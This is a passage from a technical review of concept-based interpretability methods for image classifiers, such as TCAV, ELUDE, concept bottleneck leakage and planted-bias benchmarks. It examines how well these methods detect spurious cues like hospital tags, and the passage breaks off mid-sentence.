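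The concept vectors that TCAV relies on changed most of all. For each of 32 fairly common concepts, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The mean cosine similarity between the two was 0.078 according to the text and 0.087 according to the table. In this 512-unit layer, two random vectors typically have a cosine similarity about 0.04 away from zero, so the pairs were only slightly more alike than unrelated vectors. Of the five examples in the paper, "ceiling" had the highest similarity, at 0.267, and "rock" had a similarity of −0.024. The vectors could still be used to detect their concepts, since an image with the concept scored higher than an image without it about 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

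Some of this difference could be noise from the fitting. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that the variance of a concept vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so a vector fitted on few images is partly due to chance. Comparing vectors from two halves of the same database would show how much of the difference is due to chance rather than to the change of database. However, adding examples may not be enough to make the audit itself stable, because TCAV scores do not necessarily stabilise as the vectors do, according to *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026).

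Ramaswamy and colleagues advise auditors to choose a probe dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's final layer and retrained it on the probe images to copy the network's original predictions. The new layer agreed with the old one on 75.7% of images with ADE20k and 63.7% with Pascal. They call these figures upper bounds on how much of the network an explanation can account for. That seems too strong, since the original final layer would reproduce its own predictions perfectly from the same features. The shortfall reflects the limits of what a new layer can learn from the probe images. The figures are still a usable measure of resemblance, and by them ADE20k is the better choice here.

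The advice has a drawback, though. Suppose the engineer with the knee X-rays audits her network on images from the hospital that supplied the training data. Those images will contain the tag, but it will appear alongside bone spurs as often as it did in training, so the correlation that distorted her regression will remain. Images from elsewhere might lack that correlation, but they might also contain no tags.

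### Vectors that pick up the surroundings

Two vectors for the same concept can both be accurate and still point in different directions if each reflects what tends to surround the concept in its own database. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how accurate a vector can be based on surroundings alone. They used 148 object concepts from Broden and a ResNet50, a larger network trained on everyday photographs.

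For "horse", they first fitted an ordinary linear classifier on 50 images with horses and 50 without. They then collected horse-free images that it had misclassified as horses and used them as the positive examples for a second classifier, whose training images therefore contained no horses. Averaged over the 148 concepts, these second classifiers recognised the real concept with 74% accuracy, against 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two classifiers' vectors for the same concept had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", different objects found in the same rooms.

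Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of an ordinary vector's accuracy comes from spurious correlations. Part of the resemblance between the two vectors is built into the procedure, because the first classifier chose the images that trained the second. Some of the first classifier's mistakes may also have been reasonable. If it mistook cows for horses, the second vector would reflect features of large four-legged animals as well as fields. Still, the result is another reason not to trust a vector just because its classifier is accurate.

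Swapping a whole database changes the objects, the words and the backgrounds at once. Schwalbe, Mikriukov and colleagues (2025), in *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs*, changed only the backgrounds. They cut objects out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and measured how well a concept vector could still mark out the object's region. They tested seven networks and more than 50 concepts, and report each result as a percentage change in the overlap between the marked region and the true one, relative to the average over random backgrounds.

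The vector for "boat" lost 37.9% of its overlap in front of machinery but gained 14.0% in front of water. The vector for "street sign" lost 9.7% on roads, although that is where street signs belong. Schwalbe and colleagues put most emphasis on wild animals on roads, because a driving system that failed to recognise them would be dangerous, but the changes in that case were small. The vector for "red fox" lost 0.9% on roads with one method of fitting and 2.4% with another, and "cow", "horse" and "sheep" changed by about 1% or less with the first method. Machinery reduced the overlap of the fox vectors by more than 15%, and it made nearly every concept harder to mark out, perhaps because of its busy texture.

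When Schwalbe and colleagues refitted the vectors on objects with randomised backgrounds, the new vectors pointed in clearly different directions from the originals. They did better on new backgrounds and lost little or nothing on the original photographs. If a weakness disappears after refitting, it came from the examples that defined the concept. If it persists, the network itself may represent the object differently in different places. The background photographs had no labels for the objects under test, so if a room behind a pasted chair contained other chairs, a vector that detected them would score worse. Schwalbe and colleagues filtered out such backgrounds as well as they could. They leave open whether the biases they found lead to mistakes in the networks' own predictions.

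The concept examples are also a security risk. Brown and Kvinge show in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* that an attacker can subtly change those examples to alter TCAV's results without altering the network, and that even random noise in the examples shifts TCAV's scores.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Suppose that audits with every database gave the same explanation, that the network recognises a bathroom by its toilet. That explanation assumes that the network can recognise toilets at least as well as bathrooms. If it is often wrong about whether a picture contains a toilet, it must be using something else to recognise bathrooms more reliably.

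Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training a linear classifier for each concept on the features of a ResNet18. They scored each classifier by average precision, which is high when it ranks images that contain the concept above those that don't. Since rare concepts get lower scores, they adjusted the scores as though every concept were as common as a class. For scenes, that means one image in 365, so a random ranking would score about 0.3%.

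| | Median for concepts | Median for classes |
|---|---|---|
| Broden concepts, scene classes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird attributes, bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

An explanation could still use only the few concepts that are easy to learn. To check this, the researchers used Interpretable Basis Decomposition, a method that writes a class as a weighted sum of concept vectors plus a remainder, and looked at the five most important concepts for each of ten random scenes. For every scene, at least one of these concepts was harder to learn than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all five of its concepts scored less, from "toilet" at 39.9% down to "screen door" at 9.6%. Some concepts were easier to learn than their scenes. "Water park" scored 38.3%, while its easiest concept, "roller coaster", scored 73.0%.

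The comparison somewhat disadvantages the concepts, because the network had learned its scenes from a full training set, while some Broden concepts had barely more than ten positive images. Scarce data is a weaker explanation for the bird attributes, each of which is typical of at least ten of the 200 species, and the gap there is even wider.

Ramaswamy and colleagues hold that a concept must be easy to learn to be a correct explanation, though not every easily learned concept is one. This requirement is too strict when a network combines many weak cues. A majority vote of five independent cues that are each right 70% of the time is right about 84% of the time, so the class can be easier to learn than any of the cues. The requirement makes more sense when an explanation rests on one or two concepts. If an audit reported that the knee network grades arthritis from bone spurs, but a classifier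 trained on the network's features could hardly detect them, the engineer would have good reason to look for another cue.

### How many concepts a person can use

Adding concepts is the obvious way to fill a gap in the list, but people then have to read a longer list. Ramaswamy and colleagues recruited 125 people online and showed them photographs with either a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts or example images and no concepts. Participants given a list marked which concepts were present. The interface used their marks to calculate a score for each of four scenes, and the participants then guessed which scene the network had chosen.

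| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Median time per image | Accuracy from the marked concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |

The last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene was the network's choice. The researchers selected images for which perfect marking would always give the right scene, so the errors, in about a third of cases, are due to concepts that people overlooked or marked by mistake. People who saw only examples guessed correctly 60.0% of the time and took 11.6 seconds. The concepts therefore gave little advantage, and the results varied widely between participants.

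Longer lists made people slower and less thorough but did not make the final answer noticeably worse, so the case for a limit of 32 rests partly on what participants said they wanted. When they were shown how accurate explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts were and asked to choose one, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and 6% chose 64. The participants had little background in machine learning, and Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation.

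Network Dissection uses all 1,197 Broden concepts, and the bird version of the concept bottleneck model uses 112. Cutting either list to 32 would make it easier to read but would also remove many of the concepts an audit could use to name a bias.

### Testing thousands of concepts and showing a few

A computer can score thousands of concepts and show the auditor only the twenty strongest, so an audit can test far more concepts than a person has to read. This addresses the finding about human limits, because nobody in that study read a list that a machine had already sorted.

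Sorting the concepts does not make the database matter less. The regression that explained the hockey arena already selected a handful of labels from all those in a database, and its selection changed with the database. Sorting can also favour the wrong concepts. *ICON decomposition* (2026) warns that an audit that ranks concepts by how accurately a classifier can read them from a network's activations will produce false positives, because the network need not use every concept that its activations reveal. A longer list of concepts will include more that the classifier can read but the network does not use.

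Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, work out the statistical price of a longer list. Let $C$ be the concept set, $|C|$ its size, and $n$ the number of images in the probe dataset. Measure the match between a unit and a concept by the share of images on which they agree, both being either on or off. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the measured match is within

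$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the true one for every concept on the list at once. With Pascal's 10,103 images and $\delta = 0.05$, this margin is 0.019 for 32 concepts and 0.023 for 1,197. Because the list enters only through a logarithm, making it 37 times longer widens the margin by less than a quarter.

Rare concepts cost far more. Agreement is a poor measure for them, since a unit that never responds agrees with a very rare concept on almost every image. An auditor might instead use the probability that the unit responds more strongly to an image with the concept than to one without it. The margin for that measure is

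$$r = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2|C|/\delta)}{2\rho(1-\rho)\,n}}$$

where $\rho$ is the share of images that contain the concept. For the list of 1,197 and the same images, a concept in half of the pictures has a margin of 0.046. A concept in one picture out of a thousand has a margin of 0.73, which is useless for a quantity between 0 and 1. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 2.2 million images. These are worst-case figures, and real errors will often be smaller. But long lists grow mainly by adding rare things, so the words that extend an audit's coverage are also the ones it can test least reliably.

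The guarantee also has limits that more images cannot remove. Yan and colleagues prove that the concept an audit selects is nearly as good a match as the best one on its list. If the list has no word for a hospital tag, a poor match can satisfy the theorem. The proof also assumes that the images are independent draws from the population the auditor cares about, so it does not cover a move from ADE20k to Pascal. Yan and colleagues propose repeating the audit on random resamples of the probe dataset and reporting a set of candidate concepts for each unit. This would show an auditor when a name depends on a few pictures, but resamples of Pascal contain only Pascal's images, so they cannot show whether the name would change with a different dataset.

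In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2023) raises a different doubt about long concept lists in Network Dissection. He notes that only about a quarter of the concepts in the database match any unit, even in the network with the most interpretable units, where up to 37 units share the label "airplane". He argues that a unit represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and removing the unit also removes the concept's role in the prediction. In the follow-up work he cites, removing units reduced the accuracy for a class by around 8% on average, which he considers weak evidence for such a role.

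If he is right, most of the words on a long list add nothing to an audit of single units. The network may still use the other three quarters by spreading each concept over many units, where a concept vector could find it but Network Dissection could not. Freiesleben also speculates that the useful predictive features people do not use probably far outnumber the ones they do. If so, many of the features missing from a list may have no words, and a larger dictionary would not supply them.

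### What a disagreement leaves undecided

The explanation for the hockey arena cites an ice rink when the concepts come from ADE20k and a road when they come from Pascal. Most readers will find the first more convincing because people recognise a hockey arena by its ice rink, but that isn't evidence about the network. The network may rely on the rink, the pattern of a crowd, or something neither database labels. Swapping databases shows that at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong, but not which one, and both may be.

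Agreement between two databases does not prove that a label is right, either. If the engineer audited her network on two collections of X-rays that both came from the tagged hospital, she could get "bone spur" both times. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a similar check for neurons, which repeats the search on several datasets and models, then divides the number of neurons that two searches share by the number that at least one of them found. A value near zero suggests that the search has found a peculiarity of one dataset. A high value would be reassuring only if the datasets did not share the same gap.

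It is also unclear whether these effects would be as large in other models. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested each method in a single setting, mostly on one small scene classifier. Schwalbe and colleagues found similar trends in convolutional networks and in transformers, the design behind most recent large models, but they too used networks that take only images. None of these experiments measures how much changing the database would alter an explanation of a current vision-language model, which processes images and text together. The statistical argument of Yan and colleagues does apply to other models, because it treats a unit as any function that turns an input into a number.

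To decide between two explanations, an auditor needs evidence that doesn't come from either database. She could edit the rink out of the picture and see whether the output changes, though such edits bring difficulties. A researcher who wants to test the audit method itself could instead train a network on a cue she chooses, so that she knows the right answer before the audit begins.

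## How much of a model the labelled concepts account for

An auditor who cannot name a missing feature may still be able to measure how much it matters. She can rebuild the model's behaviour from the listed concepts alone and measure the residual, which is the part of the original behaviour that the rebuilt version doesn't reproduce. Researchers have measured the residual in the weights of a network's final layer, in its accuracy, and in its predictions for individual images.

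### A class as a sum of concepts and a remainder

The final layer of a typical image classifier has a list of weights, $w_k$, for each class $k$. To score the class, the network multiplies the activations $a$ of the layer below by these weights and adds up the results. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, write the weights as a sum of concept vectors plus a remainder:

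$$w_k = s_1 q_1 + \dots + s_n q_n + r$$

The researchers fitted each concept vector $q_i$ on the outlines in Broden. The method adds concepts one at a time, always choosing the one that shrinks the remainder $r$ the most. It allows only positive weights $s_i$, because people find the absence of a concept harder to understand as an explanation than its presence. Multiplying by the activations splits the score for a single picture in the same way, with $b_k$ for a constant that belongs to the class:

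$$w_k^\top a + b_k = s_1 q_1^\top a + \dots + s_n q_n^\top a + r^\top a + b_k$$

The residual, $r^\top a$, is the part of the score that no chosen concept accounts for. In one picture of a living room, "wall" contributed 24.8% of the score, "sofa" 9.3% and "table" 6.25%, while the residual contributed 40.2%. For a ResNet50 trained on scenes, 660 object and part concepts left a mean residual of 65.9%. Zhou and colleagues take this to suggest that the concepts leave most of the network's behaviour unexplained.

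That claim may be a little strong. If the percentage compares the length of $r$ with the length of $w_k$, the remainder holds only 43% of the squared length, by Pythagoras' theorem, because it is perpendicular to the concept part. The weights also don't show how often images activate the direction $r$. If that happens rarely, a long remainder changes few scores.

A short remainder can also be misleading, because in a layer of 512 units, any 512 linearly independent vectors, even random ones, can be combined to produce every possible class vector if negative weights are allowed. Using only a few concepts with positive weights guards against this. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the remainder may never reach zero, however long the list of concepts, because a decision may depend on visual features that match no natural human concept.

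### Accuracy from the concepts alone

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, ask how accurate a network would be if it had only the concepts to work with. They score how closely the activations match each concept vector and set weak matches to zero. A small network $g$ then learns to rebuild the activations from these scores, and the unchanged upper part of the original network, $h$, classifies the result. With $v(x)$ for the concept scores of an input $x$, $y$ for its correct label, $f$ for the original network and $a_r$ for the accuracy of random guessing, the completeness score is

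$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sup_g P\left[h(g(v(x))) = y\right] - a_r}{P\left[f(x) = y\right] - a_r}$$

The symbol $\sup_g$ means the best result that any choice of $g$ achieves. A score of 1 means the concepts preserve all of the network's accuracy, and 0 means they are no better than guessing.

The completeness score does not measure how many concepts are missing, so a list with a very low score may lack only one. Yeh and colleagues imagine a model that outputs 1 when an odd number of its $m$ concepts are present, where each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows whether each concept but one is present can still only guess the output, so completeness is 0. Adding the last concept raises it to 1.

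A high score has a different weakness, because the formula compares predictions with the correct labels instead of the network's own outputs. Yeh and colleagues found four concepts with a completeness of 0.97 for a network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. By the formula, a version of the network that uses only those concepts is about 89% accurate. The two versions could disagree on about 21% of reviews if they made their mistakes on different ones. An auditor cares about the network's mistakes because that is where a bias does harm, but a concept version that reproduces none of them can still score close to 1.

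### ELUDE: labels first, then whatever is left

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, compare their explanation with the network's own predictions. They begin with the kind of regression on concept labels that explained the hockey arena. With $\hat{y}_i$ for the class the network chose for image $x_i$, and $c(x_i)$ for the image's labels, each 1 or 0, the weights $W$ minimise

$$\sum_i \text{CE}\left(\hat{y}_i,\; W c(x_i)\right) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1$$

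CE, or cross-entropy, is a penalty for giving the network's choice a low probability. The other term is the penalty that keeps the explanation short. The researchers then fix $W$ and add a term that uses the activations $a(x_i)$, choosing $U$ and $V$ to minimise

$$\sum_i \text{CE}\left(\hat{y}_i,\; W c(x_i) + V U a(x_i)\right)$$

The matrix $U$ reduces the activations to a few numbers, one for each unlabelled direction, and $V$ turns these into class scores. The researchers fit the labels first because, if they fitted everything at once, the activation term could copy the network's final layer and leave the labels with nothing to explain. Keeping the number of directions small also lets a person look at each one.

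Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a scene classifier using ADE20k and 112 of its object and part labels, and to two bird classifiers using 112 bird attributes. The table gives the share of predictions that each explanation reproduced.

| Network | Labels alone | Ceiling | With unlabelled directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor or outdoor | 95.7% | 97.7% | – |
| 16 groups of scenes | 46.2% | 78.0% | over 75% with 8 |
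| Concept bottleneck model, 200 birds | 29.4% | – | over 80% with 8 |
| Ordinary network, 200 birds | 26.6% | – | over 80% with 32 |

Six labels were enough for the indoor/outdoor classifier. Sky, tree and building counted towards outdoors, and floor, wall and ceiling towards indoors.

The ceiling is the agreement between a retrained final layer and the original one, a measure that Ramaswamy and colleagues also used to compare ADE20k with Pascal. It involves no concept labels, so the missing 22 points for the 16 groups are not evidence about the concept set. Only the gap between 46.2% and 78.0% might be due to missing concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues defend the 78.0% by saying that Interpretable Basis Decomposition explains 65.9%, but Zhou and colleagues give that figure as the share it leaves unexplained.

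Part of the drop from 95.7% to 46.2% is due to the number of classes, since a random guess is right half the time with two classes and about 6% of the time with sixteen. If we subtract chance from both the result and the ceiling, as Yeh and colleagues do with accuracy, the labels achieve 96% of what a linear fit could reach for two classes and 56% for sixteen, which is a smaller drop but still a large one.

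Even the remaining gap may not come from missing concepts. The labels reproduced 99.0% of the predictions for homes and hotels, 14.2% for workplaces, and none for seven of the sixteen groups. One of those seven was "mountains/desert/sky", although "mountain" and "sky" were both on the list of labels. ADE20k has far more pictures of some groups than of others, and a sparse linear model can do well overall even if it gets the rare groups wrong. A low score therefore shows that this explanation is incomplete, but the auditor still has to find out whether the cause is the list of labels or the model's fit.

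### What the unlabelled directions contained

To interpret the unlabelled directions, Ramaswamy and colleagues looked at the images that activated each one most and least. With only one or two directions for the 16 groups of scenes, the images had no obvious theme. With four, castle-like buildings appeared at one end of a direction and people eating at one end of another. With eight, there were directions for shop windows and golf courses. A person could supply these missing labels after seeing the images, and adding them to the list would shrink the residual.

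Some directions were less helpful. In the bird model, one picked out roadrunners and another picked out rock wrens, two species for which the attribute labels had reproduced none of the model's predictions. An auditor can learn from these directions which species the labels fail on. But "roadrunner" is the model's prediction, so a direction that picks out roadrunners does not show which feature of the bird led to it.

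A residual that fits into a few directions can still be harmful, since a single direction would be enough to encode a hospital tag. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against using a small number of unlabelled directions to claim that a model is interpretable enough.

### Concept scores that carry other information

The 29.4% match for the bird bottleneck model is surprising, because that model computes the species from its own scores for the same 112 attributes. The ordinary network's match was 26.6%, and with about 1,160 test images for each model, the difference could be chance. The activations that ELUDE added for the bottleneck model were its concept scores, so the eight directions that raised the match to over 80% must contain information that is in the scores but not in the labels.

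Some of this is ordinary error. The model may wrongly detect an orange bill and base its prediction on it, even though the label records no orange bill. Annotators also make mistakes, as with the cormorant marked as green-backed. Another cause is concept leakage, the extra information that Koh and colleagues' design lets through. Concept scores range from 0 to 1, and scores of 0.81 and 0.87 both indicate a bone spur. But the part of the model that makes the final prediction receives the exact score, and the difference between the two could indicate a hospital tag.

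*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c)$$

Here $H$ is uncertainty, $c$ the concepts as yes-or-no values and $\hat{c}$ the model's scores. The quantity is zero if the exact scores add no information about the answer $y$ beyond which concepts are present. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) separates leaked information about the task from leaked information about other concepts. The second kind can help the model correct its own errors. In either case, as *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out, the score cannot be read as the probability that the concept is present.

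*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) describes an early demonstration by Mahinpei and colleagues, in which a model classified handwritten digits as odd or even using only two concepts. The concepts were uninformative about the task, but their soft scores still gave high accuracy. The concept part had not learned to encode the answer in these scores, because the final predictor was trained after it. Each score is computed from the whole image and so preserves some of the image's structure.

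Rounding every score to 0 or 1 removes the fine differences. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* states that a model has no leakage, by definition, if its scores are rounded and its concept part is trained separately from the task. Such a model can still make errors that matter to an auditor. If the engineer's model has learned to recognise bone spurs by the tag, it gives a tagged X-ray a 1 for "bone spur", and rounding does not correct the error.

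Blocking leakage also lowers accuracy substantially when the concept list is short. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports results for bird classifiers trained with only 22 concepts. A model restricted to those concepts identified 47.61% of the birds correctly, while one with 500 additional unlabelled activations identified 73.31%. The difference of almost 26 points roughly indicates how much the task depends on information the 22 concepts leave out.

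### A separate channel for the rest

The 500 additional activations form a residual channel, a path that lets information from the image reach the final prediction without passing through a named concept. Sinha and Zhang list such channels among the remedies for leakage, because a model with a separate path is less likely to encode unlabelled information in its concept scores. Espinosa Zarlenga counts the channel as a form of leakage. Both descriptions are reasonable, since the channel moves the unlabelled information to a known place without removing it.

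*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) takes the opposite approach. It uses a technique called the information bottleneck to limit each concept's representation to information about that concept. This should make the scores easier to trust, but it cannot recover information missing from the list of concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete and that people won't accept the resulting loss of accuracy, so designers should allow what he calls benign leakage. This requires the unlabelled part to preserve the information about the answer that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept to stay in a part that a user can correct.

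To encourage this, he adds a term to the training objective that measures the model's error on the task when every predicted concept is replaced with its true value. When this term counted heavily in training, the model with 500 unlabelled activations became more accurate when users corrected its concepts. Its final layer also gave its largest weights to mostly the same concepts as the restricted model. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.31 of their five most heavily weighted concepts, compared with 2.01 without the added term. Two restricted models that differed only in their random starting point shared 4.45.

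These results show that a model with a residual channel can still use its concepts. They are less reassuring about bias, because the five largest weights are a small part of a sum over 522 inputs, and the unlabelled inputs account for much of the accuracy. Espinosa Zarlenga grants that leakage may help a model exploit spurious correlations, but he sets the problem aside because all neural networks share it. He also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, as it is to a radiologist who wants to correct a misread bone spur. The engineer looking for the tag needs the part that the concepts don't explain, though with a separate channel she can at least blank it and see which diagnoses change.

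### Completeness without labels

If an algorithm finds the concepts in the network's own activations, the list doesn't depend on what people have labelled, and it can grow until little is left unexplained. In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues (2025) cut images into segments, group segments that produce similar activations, and represent each group by a small set of directions. Whatever lies outside all of these directions goes into a final component. In their worked example, the discovered concepts have a completeness of 0.66, and the most important one contributes 0.17. The contributions add up exactly to the network's score for a class only when they include the final component, which accounts for the unexplained third.

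Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, measure what is missing against the network's own outputs, as ELUDE does. With $C(x)$ for the concept values of an input, they define the completeness error as

$$\text{MCE} = \inf_m \text{RMSE}\left(f,\; m \circ C\right)$$

This is the smallest typical difference (the root mean square over all inputs) between the network's output and any function $m$ of the concepts. They prove that it is at most $L$ times the error in rebuilding the activations from the concepts, where $L$ is the most that the rest of the network can amplify a change in the activations. A good reconstruction, which sparse autoencoders aim for, therefore limits how much of the output the concepts can miss. This limit is loose. When Kůr and colleagues rebuilt the activations of a ResNet50 from 5, 25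 or 50 concepts, the outputs changed by only about a quarter of the limit, and by a tenth of it when they used an earlier point in the network.

The guarantee holds even if the concepts are meaningless. If an auditor declared every unit in a layer a concept, the completeness error would be zero, but the audit would have explained nothing. Kůr and colleagues therefore state that the meaning of the concepts must be evaluated separately. They also point out that contributions computed from rebuilt activations may add up perfectly but still describe the rebuilt model, whose predictions can differ from the original's.

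The same caution applies to vectors named after labels. A vector called "bone spur" that actually points towards the tag would raise Yeh and colleagues' completeness score, because it carries information the network uses. ELUDE's first stage is stricter because its inputs are the yes-or-no labels people gave, which don't depend on the network's activations.

### Rare biases and high scores

The ten clinical variables could reproduce 99% of the knee network's outputs and still miss a bias. The network may use those variables correctly on every X-ray without a tag but label every tagged one severe. If 1% of the probe images have a tag, this bias can lower the fit by at most one percentage point, even if the network misclassifies most of the patients at one small hospital.

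For any explanation, if a bias changes a share $p$ of the outputs, removing it can change the agreement between the network and the explanation by no more than $p$. Rescaling makes little difference. For a two-class network with 90% accuracy, a one-point change in accuracy changes the completeness score by 2.5 points. The root mean square gives more weight to large errors, so a shift of 10 units in 1% of the outputs produces an error of 1 in an otherwise perfect fit. Such a shift is still easy to overlook if the fit has other errors of that size. A one-point change is also within the sampling error of many audits. With the 3,947 test images that Ramaswamy and colleagues used for scenes, a result of 46.2% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 1.6 points. If no probe image has a tag, the bias doesn't change the score.

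An audit can also miss a common bias if it attributes the bias's effect to a listed concept. The presence of bone spurs matched 80% of the outputs of a network that looked only at the tag, a score of 0.6 after correcting for chance, even though bone spurs had no effect on the network.

Looking at the images on which the explanation fails can reveal more than counting them. In the example with the 99% fit, every failure is an X-ray with a tag, and an engineer who looked through ten of them would probably notice the tags. The fit for the 16 groups of scenes missed more than half of the predictions, for many different reasons. In a fit like that, the tagged images would be scattered among thousands of other failures.

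## Tests with biases planted on purpose

When an audit finds no bias in a working network, nobody can tell whether it missed one, because nobody knows everything the network relies on. Researchers get around this by planting a bias. They alter the training data so that a feature of their choice predicts a label, train a network on the altered data, and check that the network uses the feature. They can then count a miss if an audit fails to report the feature, and a false alarm if it reports the feature for a second network that does not use it.

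Networks readily learn planted signals. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers added coughs to the utterances labelled "happy" in a set of emotional speech recordings. The model's score for recognising that class (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) rose from 0.761 to 0.943.

### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

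Adebayo and colleagues planted three signals in three collections of images. The collections were hand X-rays showing how far a child has developed, knee X-rays showing five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. The signals were a hospital tag reading "MGH", vertical stripes, and a blurred background. The researchers paired each signal with a single class. In one training set, for example, they pasted the tag onto every hand X-ray in the "pre-puberty" class.

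To confirm that a network had learned the signal, they took images that lacked it and that the network had assigned to some other class, then added it. With $f(x)$ for the class the network chooses, $x+c$ for the image with signal $c$ added, and $j$ for the class that carried the signal in training, the spurious score is

$$\text{spurious score} = P\left[\,f(x+c) = j \;\middle|\; f(x) \neq j\,\right]$$

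A score of 0.9 means that adding the tag makes the network classify nine out of ten of the other X-rays as "pre-puberty". Adding the tag is the kind of intervention Goyal and colleagues recommend, and it is unusually clean because the researchers made the signal themselves. They called a network biased if it scored above 0.85 for a signal, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. The comparison excluded networks between the two cut-offs, so the experiment does not cover networks in which the tag changes some decisions but not most.

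For the TCAV audit of the hand networks, a radiologist marked the features that doctors use to judge bone age, namely three sets of finger joints, the wrist and the two bones of the forearm. For the dogs, the concepts were such things as floppy ears and head type. Adebayo and colleagues then used three measures:

- For a *known signal*, they put the signal on the list of concepts and checked whether the audit of a biased network picked it out.
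- For an *unknown signal*, they left it off the list, used images without it, and checked whether the results for biased and normal networks differed at all.
- For *false alarms*, they checked whether the audit also pointed to the signal in a normal network.

The researchers compared sets of TCAV results with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could have come from the same distribution. The audit detected the tag and the stripes when they were on the list of concepts, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it explicitly. When the planted signal was not on the list, the test could not distinguish the concept rankings of biased networks from those of normal ones for any of the three signals.

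One likely reason is that the tag identifies only one of the five classes of hand X-ray. The network still has to use the bones to separate the other four, so the clinical concepts remain as relevant as before. A doctor who read the audit would conclude that the network uses the right joints, which would be true for most of its decisions.

The test could have missed a small shift in the scores of six clinical concepts. But the comparison already gave the audit an advantage, because an engineer who receives one finished network has no matching normal network to compare it with.

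The result on false alarms is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that TCAV raises fewer false alarms than heatmaps, which show how much each pixel contributed to the output and often highlighted a tag even in networks that ignored it. But they measure TCAV's false alarms by how similar its results are for normal and biased networks, with high similarity being bad, and their table records no significant difference between the two. By that definition, the result would suggest false alarms. They instead take it, together with a comparison of means, as evidence that the normal networks do not rely on the signals. They may be right, but their conclusion about false alarms has weaker support than the other two.

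They also tried ACE, a method that cuts images into segments and uses them as concepts, so nobody has to think of the tag first. The segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples they tested, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### What 200 people made of the explanations

An explanation can contain a clue that a statistical test misses, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious signals but not the other. Participants saw the network's predictions alone or with one of three explanations: a heatmap, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

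| Explanation | Normal network, uninformed | Normal network, informed | Biased network, uninformed | Biased network, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

The uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the biased network, whichever explanation they saw. Among the informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores conclusively rejected it.

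The published table nevertheless marks all three ratings of 3 that uninformed people gave the biased network as statistically significant. Both statements can be true, because the significance test compares each explanation with no explanation, where the median was 4. Explanations made uninformed people less confident in the biased network, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not stop a deployment. When the explanation was influential training images, the normal network also got a 3, so that explanation seems to have lowered confidence whether or not the network was biased.

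The TCAV ratings suggest that the warning had a smaller effect than the conclusion implies. People who saw TCAV scores rated the biased network one point below the normal one whether or not they had been warned, and the warning lowered both ratings by one point. General suspicion can't fully explain the lower ratings, since warned participants who saw no explanation gave the biased network a 4. Because the ratings are medians on a five-point scale, a one-point difference could also hide quite different distributions of answers.

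### Traces that a classifier can find and people cannot

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the claim that explanations reveal nothing about unknown signals. They replace the human reader with a classifier that predicts from one explanation whether the network being explained is biased.

The researchers used two collections of computer-generated shapes, one flat (dSprites) and one three-dimensional (3dshapes), and planted a small square in the corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 biased networks and 100 normal ones. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. The classifier's test accuracy is the Explainer Divergence Score, and guessing would score 0.5.

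The idea comes from information theory. If the classifier were perfect for its task, its average loss $\ell$, measured in bits, would be

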